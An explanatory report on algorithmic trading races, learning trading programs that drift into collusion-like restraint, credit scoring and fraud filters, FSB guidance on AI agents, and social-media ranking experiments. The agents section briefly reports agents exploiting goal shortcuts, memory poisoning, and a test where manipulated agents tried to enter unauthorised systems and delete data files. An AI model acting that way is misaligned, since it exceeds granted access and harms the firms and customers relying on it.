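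They counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel offers in the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market, at almost the same moment, and at least one attempt succeeded and at least one failed. They valued the prize by comparing the price in the race with the market price shortly afterwards.

The average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day, about one a minute, and these accounted for 22% of its trading volume. The average race was worth only about £2 to the winner, and about a fifth of races showed a loss one second later. Six firms won 82% of all races.

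Aquilina and colleagues express the cost as a tax on trading:

latency arbitrage tax = daily race profits ÷ daily trading volume outside races

This tax came to 0.53 basis points (hundredths of one per cent), or about 53p on a £10,000 share trade. The average effective spread, a standard measure of the cost of trading immediately, was just over 3 basis points, or a little over £3 on the same trade. Dividing the tax by the spread suggests that removing latency arbitrage would cut the cost of liquidity by an estimated 17%.

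A loss of 53p is too small for anyone to investigate, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that across all trading the prize is about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The worldwide prize adds up to Knight's entire loss in less than five weeks. The comparison is loose because much of the $5 billion passes from one trader to another, although firms spend part of it on ever-faster equipment that does little for anyone else.

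The London figures are reliable for the market and period they cover, but the global figure is extrapolated from them. Race profits closely tracked trading volume in London, but may not on other exchanges. The global estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together messages must arrive to count as one race. It excludes futures, currencies and bonds, where similar races occur.

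### How algorithms can learn to collude

Another gradual harm could arise if trading programs learned to compete less aggressively. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, study informed speculators, who know something about an asset's value that its price does not yet reflect. If these traders buy aggressively, they push the price up and lose their advantage. They would all earn more if they all bought less aggressively.

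An invented example shows the incentives. Two traders know that a share is worth $1.20 more than its current price. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by one cent, and both pay the final price.

| Shares bought by A and B | Rise in price | Profit for A | Profit for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 and 40,000 | 80 cents | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 30,000 and 30,000 | 60 cents | $18,000 | $18,000 |
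| 45,000 and 30,000 | 75 cents | $20,250 | $13,500 |

Buying 40,000 each is the competitive outcome, since neither trader can then do better by changing its own order. Buying 30,000 each is the collusive outcome. A could earn an extra $2,250 in one round by buying 45,000 instead. But if B responds by buying 40,000 in every later round, A does best to do the same, and earns $2,000 less per round than if both had kept to 30,000. Keeping to 30,000 is therefore more profitable for any trader that values the next round's profit at more than about 53% of this round's. Other investors are worse off under collusion because the price moves only 60 cents towards the true value instead of 80, which makes it less informative.

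Real traders cannot see each other's orders, but they can see the price. If the price rises more than it would if both were holding back, each can infer that the other bought too much and respond by trading aggressively. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. Random trading by others adds noise, which makes the price a less reliable signal. This fits Dou and colleagues' finding that such strategies emerge when this noise is low and when many investors trade without regard to information.

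People could program such a strategy deliberately, but nobody did in the simulations by Dou and colleagues. The researchers replaced the speculators in a theoretical model with programs that use reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Yang (2025), who discusses the paper in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, writes that the programs use a form of reinforcement learning called Q-learning and play an endlessly repeated version of a trading game that Albert Kyle published in 1985.

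A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimated long-run profit, Q, for each order it could place in each situation. After every round it updates one entry:

Q(s, x) ← (1 − α) Q(s, x) + α [u + ρ max Q(s′, x′)]

Here s is the situation the program observed, which can include past prices, x is the order it placed, u is the profit from that round, and s′ is the new situation. The term max Q(s′, x′) is the highest estimate in the table for any order x′ the program could place next. The number ρ sets how much future profit counts, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result shifts the estimate. The program usually selects the order with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random.

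Slides by Dou and colleagues give the target that this process approximates:

V(s) = max over x of { E[u | s, x] + ρ E[V(s′) | s, x] }

V(s) is the value of being in situation s, and E is the expected value. The program doesn't need a theory of the market or information that rivals exist. The table can hold different entries for situations that follow calm and sharp price moves, so a program can learn a price-trigger strategy by trial and error.

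Dou and colleagues identify a second route, which they call over-pruning bias, that does not require punishing rivals. Suppose a program with a learning rate of 0.1 estimates that aggressive orders earn $1,000 and cautious ones $900, and ignore future rounds for simplicity. If an aggressive order then loses $1,000, the new estimate is 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × (−$1,000), or $800, so the program switches to cautious orders and has little chance to discover that $800 is too low. If the order had instead earned $3,000, the estimate would have risen to $1,200, but the program would have kept trading aggressively and ordinary results would have corrected the error. Errors caused by bad luck therefore last longer than those caused by good luck, and because profits on large orders vary more, a program is most likely to abandon those orders too early. If all the speculators learn this way, they all drift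 towards caution and their profits rise above the competitive level.

An earlier version of the paper by Dou and colleagues attributes the combined result to both artificial intelligence and artificial stupidity. It reports that the learning bias persists even when prices are highly efficient and price-trigger strategies do not appear. A regulator who looked only for signs of punishment between firms would therefore miss the part of the problem caused by the learning bias.

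In the opinion article *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion". He argues that to collude is to make a secret agreement, and that by the Wharton paper's own account there is no agreement, communication or intent. This is a fair point about ordinary language, but in the model less informative prices still harm other investors, whether or not anyone intended it. The lack of an agreement would also make enforcement difficult under any rule that requires proof of one.

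All of these results come from simulations, which is a stronger reason for caution. Yang notes that the paper examines behaviour after learning has settled down. Real markets may never stay stable long enough for that, since firms enter and leave, rewrite their programs and react to news. A program that learned restraint against one set of rivals could face a different set the next month. Real firms also combine learning methods with rules and human decisions, which may weaken or strengthen the effect. The simulations establish that collusive profits can arise without anyone planning them, but not that any firm earns such profits today or how much they would cost investors.

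Testing for collusion between trading algorithms would be difficult in practice. A firm's high profits could come from competing less aggressively, from speed or from better information, and a regulator would need to know what the same market would have looked like with stronger competition. A more direct test would be to run firms' actual learning programs against one another in a controlled setting, if the firms agreed to hand them over.

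### What investors gained

Trading algorithms cause these harms, but they also bring a large benefit by making trading cheaper. Aquilina and colleagues, who do not defend high-frequency trading, accept that the move from human to electronic markets clearly and measurably improved liquidity and lowered the cost of trading. They cite several studies of this fall in costs, including Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011). A narrower spread saves money for everyone who wants to trade immediately, including pension funds and small savers.

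Most of the decline in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms cut their reaction times from thousandths of a second to millionths. The decline is therefore good evidence that replacing human intermediaries with computers made trading cheaper, but much weaker evidence that the later gains in speed did.

For an ordinary saver, the balance of benefits and harms still looks favourable. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that a cost of 53p on a £10,000 trade is too small to affect anyone's retirement plans. Large investors have more reason to care, because they trade billions of pounds and would benefit from a 17% cut in trading costs. Acute failures are harder to compare with these costs. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of the Flash Crash, and Knight bore its own loss, but the next faulty program may belong to a firm that cannot cover its losses.

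Electronic trading could continue without latency arbitrage. Aquilina and colleagues favour frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange gathers orders over a very short interval and processes them together, so that traders compete on price and a lead of a few microseconds is rarely worth anything. Batch auctions would not address a faulty router or a badly designed sell order, which need separate limits. The few firms that win most of the races, and others who profit from the contest for speed, also have a financial interest in keeping the present design.

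## Automated lending, fraud checks and payment agents

A lender cannot learn from any record whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, whereas complete message records exposed the trading races on the London Stock Exchange. A bank can therefore wrongly refuse the same kinds of applicants for years without any sign of trouble in its accounts.

### From an application to a decision

The traditional credit model uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the applicant and converts the total into a probability of default, p, within a set period. An invented model with three facts might look like this:

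ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = −3.5 + 3d + 0.8m − 0.1y

Here d is the share of income spent on debt payments, m is the number of payments missed in the past year, and y is the number of years in the current job. Analysts choose the weights that best fit past loans. An applicant who spends 30% of their income on debt payments, has missed one payment and has held the same job for five years gets a total of −2.3, which converts to a 9.1% chance of default.

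The lender also needs a cut-off. Suppose it earns £800 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £6,000 on one that defaults. It breaks even when (1 − p) × 800 equals p × 6,000, where p is the default probability, so the cut-off is about 11.8%. The software therefore approves this applicant, for an expected profit of about £180. A second missed payment would raise the estimate to 18%, and the software would refuse.

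The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, surveyed current practice in the June 2026 consultation draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Several banks now approve or decline applications for credit cards and car loans with neural networks or gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Some add "alternative data", such as cash flow, that a standard credit file leaves out. This can help people with little credit history get credit, but the lender may find it much harder to explain a refusal.

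### The selective-labels problem

Selective labels are outcomes that a decision-maker sees only for the cases it accepted. To see how they can cause harm, suppose 8% of applicants with short credit histories would default, so lending to them is profitable at the cut-off above. The lender has made only 20 such loans, and 200 more of these people apply each year. The lender's next decisions depend on how those 20 loans turned out.

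| Defaults in first 20 loans | Estimated default rate | Loans made next year | New defaults | Estimate a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 200 | 16 | 7.7% |
| 4 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 20% |

A lender whose early borrowers did well lends to everyone and corrects its estimate as defaults occur, but one that stops lending after a bad start gets no new data to correct its estimate. The bad start need not reflect prejudice or a fault in the code, since four or more defaults among 20 borrowers would happen about 7% of the time by chance alone. Each year, the lender that stops turns away about 184 people who would have repaid and forgoes roughly £51,000 in profit. In the simulations by Dou and colleagues, trading programs abandoned aggressive orders too early for much the same reason.

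One remedy is to lend to some people the model would reject. If the second lender approved 50 of the 200 at random, it should expect four defaults, which would bring its estimate down to 11.4%, just under the cut-off. If the 20% estimate were correct, the experiment would cost the lender about £28,000. Lenders can instead use reject inference, which estimates how rejected applicants would have behaved by looking at accepted borrowers who resemble them. This is cheaper, but it assumes that the two groups are alike, which is uncertain.

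The FSB also warns of this feedback loop, but one of its own success stories has a related gap. A large regional bank used machine learning to monitor small-business loans. In 2022 it identified over 95% of the loans that went bad, at least three months before repayment trouble began. It contacted the owners early, and over 80% of the borrowers it had identified as at risk avoided default. But some of them would have recovered without help, and the case study has no comparison group to show how many. It also omits the number of healthy businesses the model flagged by mistake.

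### Evidence of unequal pricing

It is difficult to show that a lender treats groups unequally, because the groups can also differ in risk. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, addressed this problem in the American mortgage market. Two government-sponsored companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, take on the default risk of many mortgages in return for a fee, which they set using a grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. The lender therefore faces the same credit cost for any two borrowers in the same cell of the grid, so something other than credit risk must explain a difference in their interest rates.

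Within those cells, Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates. Bartlett and colleagues estimated the total cost to minority borrowers, including those with federally insured loans, at over $450 million a year. An earlier version of the paper put the gap at 7.9 basis points on home purchase loans, or about $237 a year on a $300,000 mortgage, which few borrowers would notice. Online "fintech" lenders, which rely more heavily on algorithms, had gaps similar to other lenders' on the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans but smaller gaps on some federally insured loans.

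Bhutta and Hizmo (2021) disputed this kind of finding in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* In a sample of federally insured loans, they too found racial gaps in interest rates, but these were offset by differences in discount points, the upfront payments borrowers can make in exchange for a lower rate. A study that measures only the rate could therefore mistake a different choice of contract for a worse price. The size of the harm is still unsettled, but the dispute gives little support to the hope that removing the loan officer is enough to end unequal pricing.

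More accurate prediction can also widen gaps between racial and ethnic groups. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared a traditional statistical model with machine learning for predicting defaults on American mortgages. Machine learning predicted better overall, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch. The paper attributes most of the change to the newer method's greater flexibility in relating ordinary financial facts to default, rather than to its inferring race from other data. Removing race and every proxy for it from the data would not have prevented that effect.

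### Wrongful fraud flags

Because fraud is rare, even an accurate filter can stop more honest payments than fraudulent ones. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a filter catches 90% of frauds and wrongly stops 0.5% of honest payments. Out of a million payments, it stops 900 frauds and 4,995 honest payments, so about 85% of the payments it stops are honest. A declined card may delay the customer by a few minutes, as it did Allen on his drive to California, but a frozen or closed account can prevent someone from receiving wages or paying rent.

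There is little public evidence on how often banks make these mistakes. Some of the clearest figures come from unemployment benefits in Michigan, where from 2013 a state computer system called MiDAS accused claimants of fraud, often with no human review. The state agency later re-examined more than 22,000 of these automated findings and concluded that about 93% were wrong. That error rate is a poor guide to how a well-run bank's filter performs, but the case shows that an automated system can make thousands of wrong accusations before its operator checks them.

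Bank customers may struggle to correct an error because they cannot find out what it was. Anti-money-laundering laws in Britain and the United States restrict what a bank may reveal once it has reported a suspicion to the authorities, so that criminals do not learn they are under investigation. The restriction also leaves innocent customers with nothing specific to rebut.

Banks also tend to measure the fraud they prevent more fully than the honest payments they stop by mistake. The FSB describes a large international bank whose AI agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes detection rules, which analysts must approve before they take effect. The agent has helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier. The case study doesn't include a figure for honest payments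 stopped, although the FSB reports that authorities have seen false alarms fall in the sector more generally.

### Independent checks on models

Banks had formal methods for checking models well before the current wave of AI. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, issued their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. Even a sound credit model could create model risk if a bank used it for a type of loan it was not built for.

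The regulators wanted banks to have each model validated by people who had not built it and had no stake in its approval. They were to check whether the theory and data made sense, monitor the model in use, and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. Documentation had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it worked and where it was weak. Banks were also to review each model at least once a year, which is the main defence against drift.

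Comparing a lending model's predictions with outcomes is less informative when lenders see repayment only for the loans they approve, a problem known as selective labels. A lender that refuses everyone with a short credit history never learns which of them would have repaid, though its predictions for the borrowers it accepts may be excellent. A validator who tests only those predictions would pass the model. To find mistaken refusals, the lender can approve a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, or the validator can use data from other lenders.

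The FSB's 2026 practices keep the principle of independence and extend it to newer systems. Testing and audit should stay separate from development, and the staff who monitor a system after launch should not be the ones who designed it. The FSB also notes that an outside supplier may change the model underneath a product without adequate notice, a problem that was less pressing when banks built most models themselves. After such a change, the bank's validation applies to the old model rather than the one in use.

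### The right to reasons

A bank's internal reviews do not directly help an applicant it has refused, but American law gives that person a right to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must name the factors that counted, such as missed payments or high debts, however complicated its software may be. It cannot simply reply that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

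Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions when a contract requires such a decision, when the person explicitly consents, or when specific legislation authorises it. Credit reference agencies seemed to fall outside this rule because they supply a score and leave the lending decision to a bank.

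In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case began when a woman who had been refused a loan asked the German credit agency SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms and treated the details as a trade secret. The court reasoned that a narrower reading of the law would leave a gap, because the agency could point to the bank as the decision-maker, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

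Under the ruling, whether Article 22 applies depends on how the lender uses the score. A bank that considers the score alongside a real review by staff may fall outside the article. If staff simply follow the score, their involvement should make little difference, though an outsider will struggle to prove that they do this.

In February 2025 the court added detail in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had assessed a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the relevant authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

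Reasons help a person challenge a wrong fact, such as a debt that belongs to someone else. They help much less when the lender has misjudged a whole group. Each applicant in the selective-labels example would receive a truthful reason, "short credit history", but could not tell from it that the lender had made this mistake.

### Agents that act on accounts

A credit model produces one estimate, and the lender's software can do only a few things with it. An AI agent plans its own steps towards a goal and carries them out with software tools, so an agent with access to an account could compare suppliers, choose one and pay it. According to *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026), a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, 52% of financial-sector respondents to a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey said they were actively adopting agents, with 29% running pilots and 23% further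 along. Current uses include fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. In its June draft, the FSB found little evidence of generative AI trading entirely by itself.

The FSB notes that an agent can take hundreds of steps and go wrong at any of them. If each of 200 steps had an independent 0.1% chance of error, about 18% of tasks would contain at least one error. An agent can also misread its goal or find a shortcut that satisfies the instructions but not their purpose. An attacker can plant false information in material the agent consults, a technique called memory poisoning. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the FSB's final report in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files.

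The FSB doubts that staff can watch agents' decisions in real time as their use grows. Its June draft therefore concentrated on limiting in advance what an agent can do. A firm would give each agent an identifier and the minimum access its task requires, and would define which actions it may never take and which need a person's approval. For payments, especially from customers' funds, the FSB suggested:

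- approval by one person, or by two, for transactions above a certain value;
- no direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute the payment;
- a record of every transaction the agent makes.

The FSB left each firm to set the value. A limit on single transactions protects well against one disastrous transfer, but an agent could still send a hundred payments just below it, much as Knight's router sent millions of modest orders. A firm would also need to limit the total over an hour or a day. Neither limit would catch an agent that routinely picks a slightly overpriced supplier. Detecting that would require comparing many purchases later, which is a good reason to keep the transaction record.

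A reviewer who sees hundreds of sound requests may start approving them without reading them. The draft advised firms to investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. But a high approval rate could also mean that the agent's recommendations are sound. Adding a few test requests that the reviewer should reject would help a firm tell the difference.

### The final FSB practices

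The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026 with stronger advice on agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB now calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the level of oversight should also reflect how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. Such triggers can cover risks that a payment's size does not reveal. For example, a £50 payment to a new overseas account may deserve more attention than a £50,000 payment to a landlord the firm has paid for years.

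The FSB also withdrew its June suggestion that firms adapt their human resources controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The comparison had some practical sense, since firms already know how to give staff identities, restrict their access and remove it when they leave. But an agent told to cut costs may not understand, as a clerk usually would, that it still has to pay the tax bill. In the final text, the FSB warns instead that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. It adds, in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A firm would therefore have reason to retest an approved agent after giving it access to another payment system.

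The FSB's 12 practices are not binding. The FSB presents them as options that firms can adapt to their size and risks, and it has no power to fine a bank that ignores them. Binding duties have to come from national law and regulators. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has begun work on its own rules for agents, and PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the planned framework will cover agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them, accountability and the execution of transactions.

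## Ranking systems on social media

A social media company can record a user's response to a post within seconds and use it to choose the next post, whereas a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Each choice of post matters little, but the worry is that thousands of them could affect a person's mood or how supporters of rival parties feel about each other.

### How a feed chooses posts

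The platform's software first gathers candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and others from strangers whose posts resemble those the user has responded to before.

A model then predicts how likely the user is to react to each candidate in various ways. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

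Next, the software combines the predictions into one score. In its simplest form, this is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each w is the weight the company gives that reaction. Suppose a like has a weight of 1, and take two invented posts:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply has weight 2 | Score if a reply has weight 5 |
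|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Political insult | 8% | 5% | 0.18 | 0.33 |

Raising the weight of a reply from 2 to 5 moves the insult above the photo, even though the user, the posts and the predictions stay the same. The company could also count taps on "not interested" against a post. If the chance of such a tap is 0.1% for the photo and 1% for the insult, giving it a weight of −10 changes the scores at a reply weight of 5 to 0.24 for the photo and 0.23 for the insult, so the photo ranks first again.

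The software ranks the posts by score, usually with adjustments, for example to fit in advertisements. The company then uses the record of what the user watched, liked or skipped to update its predictions. It has no such record for posts it did not show, so it may never learn that the user would have enjoyed some of them, just as a lender that turns away a whole group of applicants may never learn that some would have repaid.

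This last step can turn a mild interest into a large part of the feed. Suppose 5% of the videos in a user's feed are about weight loss, and the user never asks for more of them but watches them 20% longer than other videos. If the software responds by raising the odds of showing weight-loss videos by 20% each day, they make up a quarter of the feed after ten days and two-thirds after twenty. This is only a sketch of the mechanism, because real users get bored and real platforms limit repetition.

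### What people react to and what they want

Ranking by engagement treats a reaction as a sign that the person wants more of the same. Economists call a preference inferred from behavior a revealed preference, and what people say they want a stated preference. The two can differ. For example, people who slow down to look at a car crash may not say they want to see more of them.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users to compare the platform's algorithmic ranking with a chronological feed. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and any hostility towards political opponents, and said how the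 tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

Twitter's algorithm selected tweets with more emotion and hostility than those in the chronological selection. An earlier version of the paper, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), gives effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers normally vary. The algorithm's tweets made users feel worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD) and better about their own side (0.08 SD). Users said they valued the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall than the chronological ones (0.06 SD), but valued its political tweets less (0.18 SD).

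The researchers also built a third timeline from the tweets that each user said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with the user's views. Stated preferences have other weaknesses. People may give the answer they think a researcher wants, and companies collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, which makes stated preferences harder to predict. The study also measured users' feelings immediately after they read a tweet, and those feelings may fade by the next day.

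### Experiments that changed people's feeds

Researchers have looked for lasting effects by changing people's feeds for days or months. Many measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Participants rate both parties on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, and researchers take the difference.

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one greatly changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Experiments that removed reshared posts or political advertisements also found no effect on attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment in which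 Nyhan and colleagues substantially reduced what people saw from sources that shared their politics. This also reduced their exposure to uncivil posts and to sources that repeatedly posted misinformation, but it did not make them less polarised.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2024) reports a more targeted experiment on X, formerly Twitter, which had a different result. A browser extension intercepted each batch of 35 posts, including five advertisements, before the user saw it. A remote server scored the posts for hostility towards the other party and for anti-democratic attitudes, then moved posts that expressed either one up or down the feed. Moving these posts down for ten days narrowed the thermometer gap by 2.1 points.

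In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used X's own settings instead. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, roughly a quarter had used the chronological feed beforehand.

Switching to the algorithm moved those people's political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an overall index. The confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be much smaller. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect,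 although about three times as many people took part in that half of the experiment. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarisation or on which party people said they supported.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and longest of these independent experiments. In it, 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X installed an extension that ran from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers randomly assigned them to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. Two moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. A fourth added posts that challenged political stereotypes, and the fifth added news from a politically mixed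 set of reputable sources.

Together, the alternatives reduced an index of polarisation by 0.027 SD and narrowed the thermometer gap by about 1.5 points. That gap has widened by about 0.6 points a year in America over recent decades, so this would reverse two and a half years of widening. Well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for opponents and support for political violence did not change significantly. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly those who received the added news or the challenges to stereotypes. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rose by 19 on X, so a less divisive feed need not greatly reduce the time people spend on a platform.

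### Why the results differ

One explanation is that the studies measured different things. Annoyance after reading a tweet changes more easily than an opinion about a war, which changes more easily than party loyalty. The University of St.Gallen's account of the X experiment suggests that political identity may take much longer to shift than the several weeks the experiment lasted.

The amount of political material also varied between studies. Nyhan and colleagues found that only a small share of what Facebook users saw was explicitly about politics or news, so even a drastic reordering changed little of the political content they saw. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly.

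An algorithm can also affect what people see after they switch it off. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after switching it off, so their chronological feeds still contained posts from those accounts. This could also explain the null result of the 2020 Meta experiment, which only switched the algorithm off. But X in 2023 and Facebook in 2020 were different services with different owners, and nobody has run the same test on both.

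Some effects are also too small for most studies to find. Using the same standards as for the error-rate calculation (5% significance and 80% power), the number of people needed in each of two groups is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.17 SD takes about 540 people per group, while detecting one of 0.027 SD takes about 21,500. Stray and colleagues needed fewer because they also used each participant's earlier answers, which removes much of the variation between people. Their result still deserves some caution because they had ten main outcomes. If there were no real effects, ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of similar size with a different method, which gives the result some support.

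Exposure in the experiments was often short. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports YouTube experiments in which participants picked a series of videos from recommendations the researchers had manipulated. The recommendations changed what people watched, but hardly changed their attitudes after five videos. The paper does not rule out effects from years of viewing or on unusually susceptible people.

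All of these trials probably also miss part of what a platform-wide change would do. Stray and colleagues altered the feeds of scattered individuals, and only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. Politicians and journalists had no reason to post differently, but they might if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, and users' friends would share different things. Nobody has measured that effect, and it could make the harm from engagement ranking larger than the experiments suggest.

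### Adolescents' well-being

The evidence on adolescents is weaker. The mixed results that Beyens and colleagues found are correlations, and a third factor, such as poor sleep, could make a teenager both unhappier and more likely to scroll. An experiment can rule out such explanations, but the two large experiments that measured well-being, by Gauthier and colleagues and by Stray and colleagues, studied adults. Neither found a significant effect, but we can infer little from that about a 14-year-old who watches video after video about dieting.

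### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union regulates recommender systems, the software that ranks and suggests content, although this evidence is not yet settled. Its Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024, and for the largest platforms it covers the design of the service as well as individual illegal posts. Each year these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services, including how their recommender systems contribute to them. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. Independent auditors check whether they comply, approved researchers can request data, and users must have a feed option that does not rely on profiling them.

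Data access could help most with gradual harm. Milli and Stray and their colleagues had to collect posts from volunteers' browsers. With a platform's own records, researchers could measure how often millions of users, including those on phones, received one sad video after another. Finding out how those videos affected users would still take an experiment, which usually needs the company's cooperation or a workaround like a browser extension.

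The feed without profiling is probably a weaker safeguard than it looks. In the X experiment, 76% of participants were already on the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and moving them off it did not reverse its political effects. The option is useful to people who choose it early, but few are likely to use it early unless it becomes the default.

### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission, which enforces these rules, was already investigating Meta in 2024 and stepped up its scrutiny of addictive design in 2026. "Addictive design" has no precise definition. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) uses the term for a whole service that combines design features, user data and algorithms to keep people engaged for as long as possible. Endless scrolling removes the natural stopping points. Uncertainty about when the next good video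 will appear also encourages users to continue, as uncertain payouts do on slot machines.

In February the Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok had broken the Act through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommendations. The Commission also thought TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. TikTok called this description of its platform "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission* (2026). American states have also sued TikTok over its design.

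The Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook in July. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (European Commission, 2026) states that Meta disregarded available information about how long minors use the services at night. The Commission wanted Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommendations less dependent on engagement. *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog, argues that the finding has a "contestable legal basis" and is better understood as strategic and symbolic.

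A second case against TikTok, announced on 6 November, targets its ranking system. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials said EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommendations. The Commission is concerned about "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them, even though each video may comply with TikTok's rules.

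According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission believes that TikTok's algorithm gives viewing time more weight than a user's explicit request to see less of something. In the invented example above, the "not interested" button would have too little weight to move the insult down. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on explicit preferences, make its controls easier to use, and test the algorithm regularly.

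Milli and colleagues found that a timeline built from stated preferences contained less hostile material, which gives this remedy some support. But they studied political tweets. A person with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more videos about weight loss, and a feed that followed explicit preferences would supply them. A limit on repetition would work better in that case. To show that TikTok's ranking is responsible, the Commission would also need to compare what users received with what they had searched for or chosen to follow. Milli and colleagues point out that people once blamed YouTube's recommendations for leading users to extreme political channels, but later studies found that many had arrived through outside links and subscriptions.

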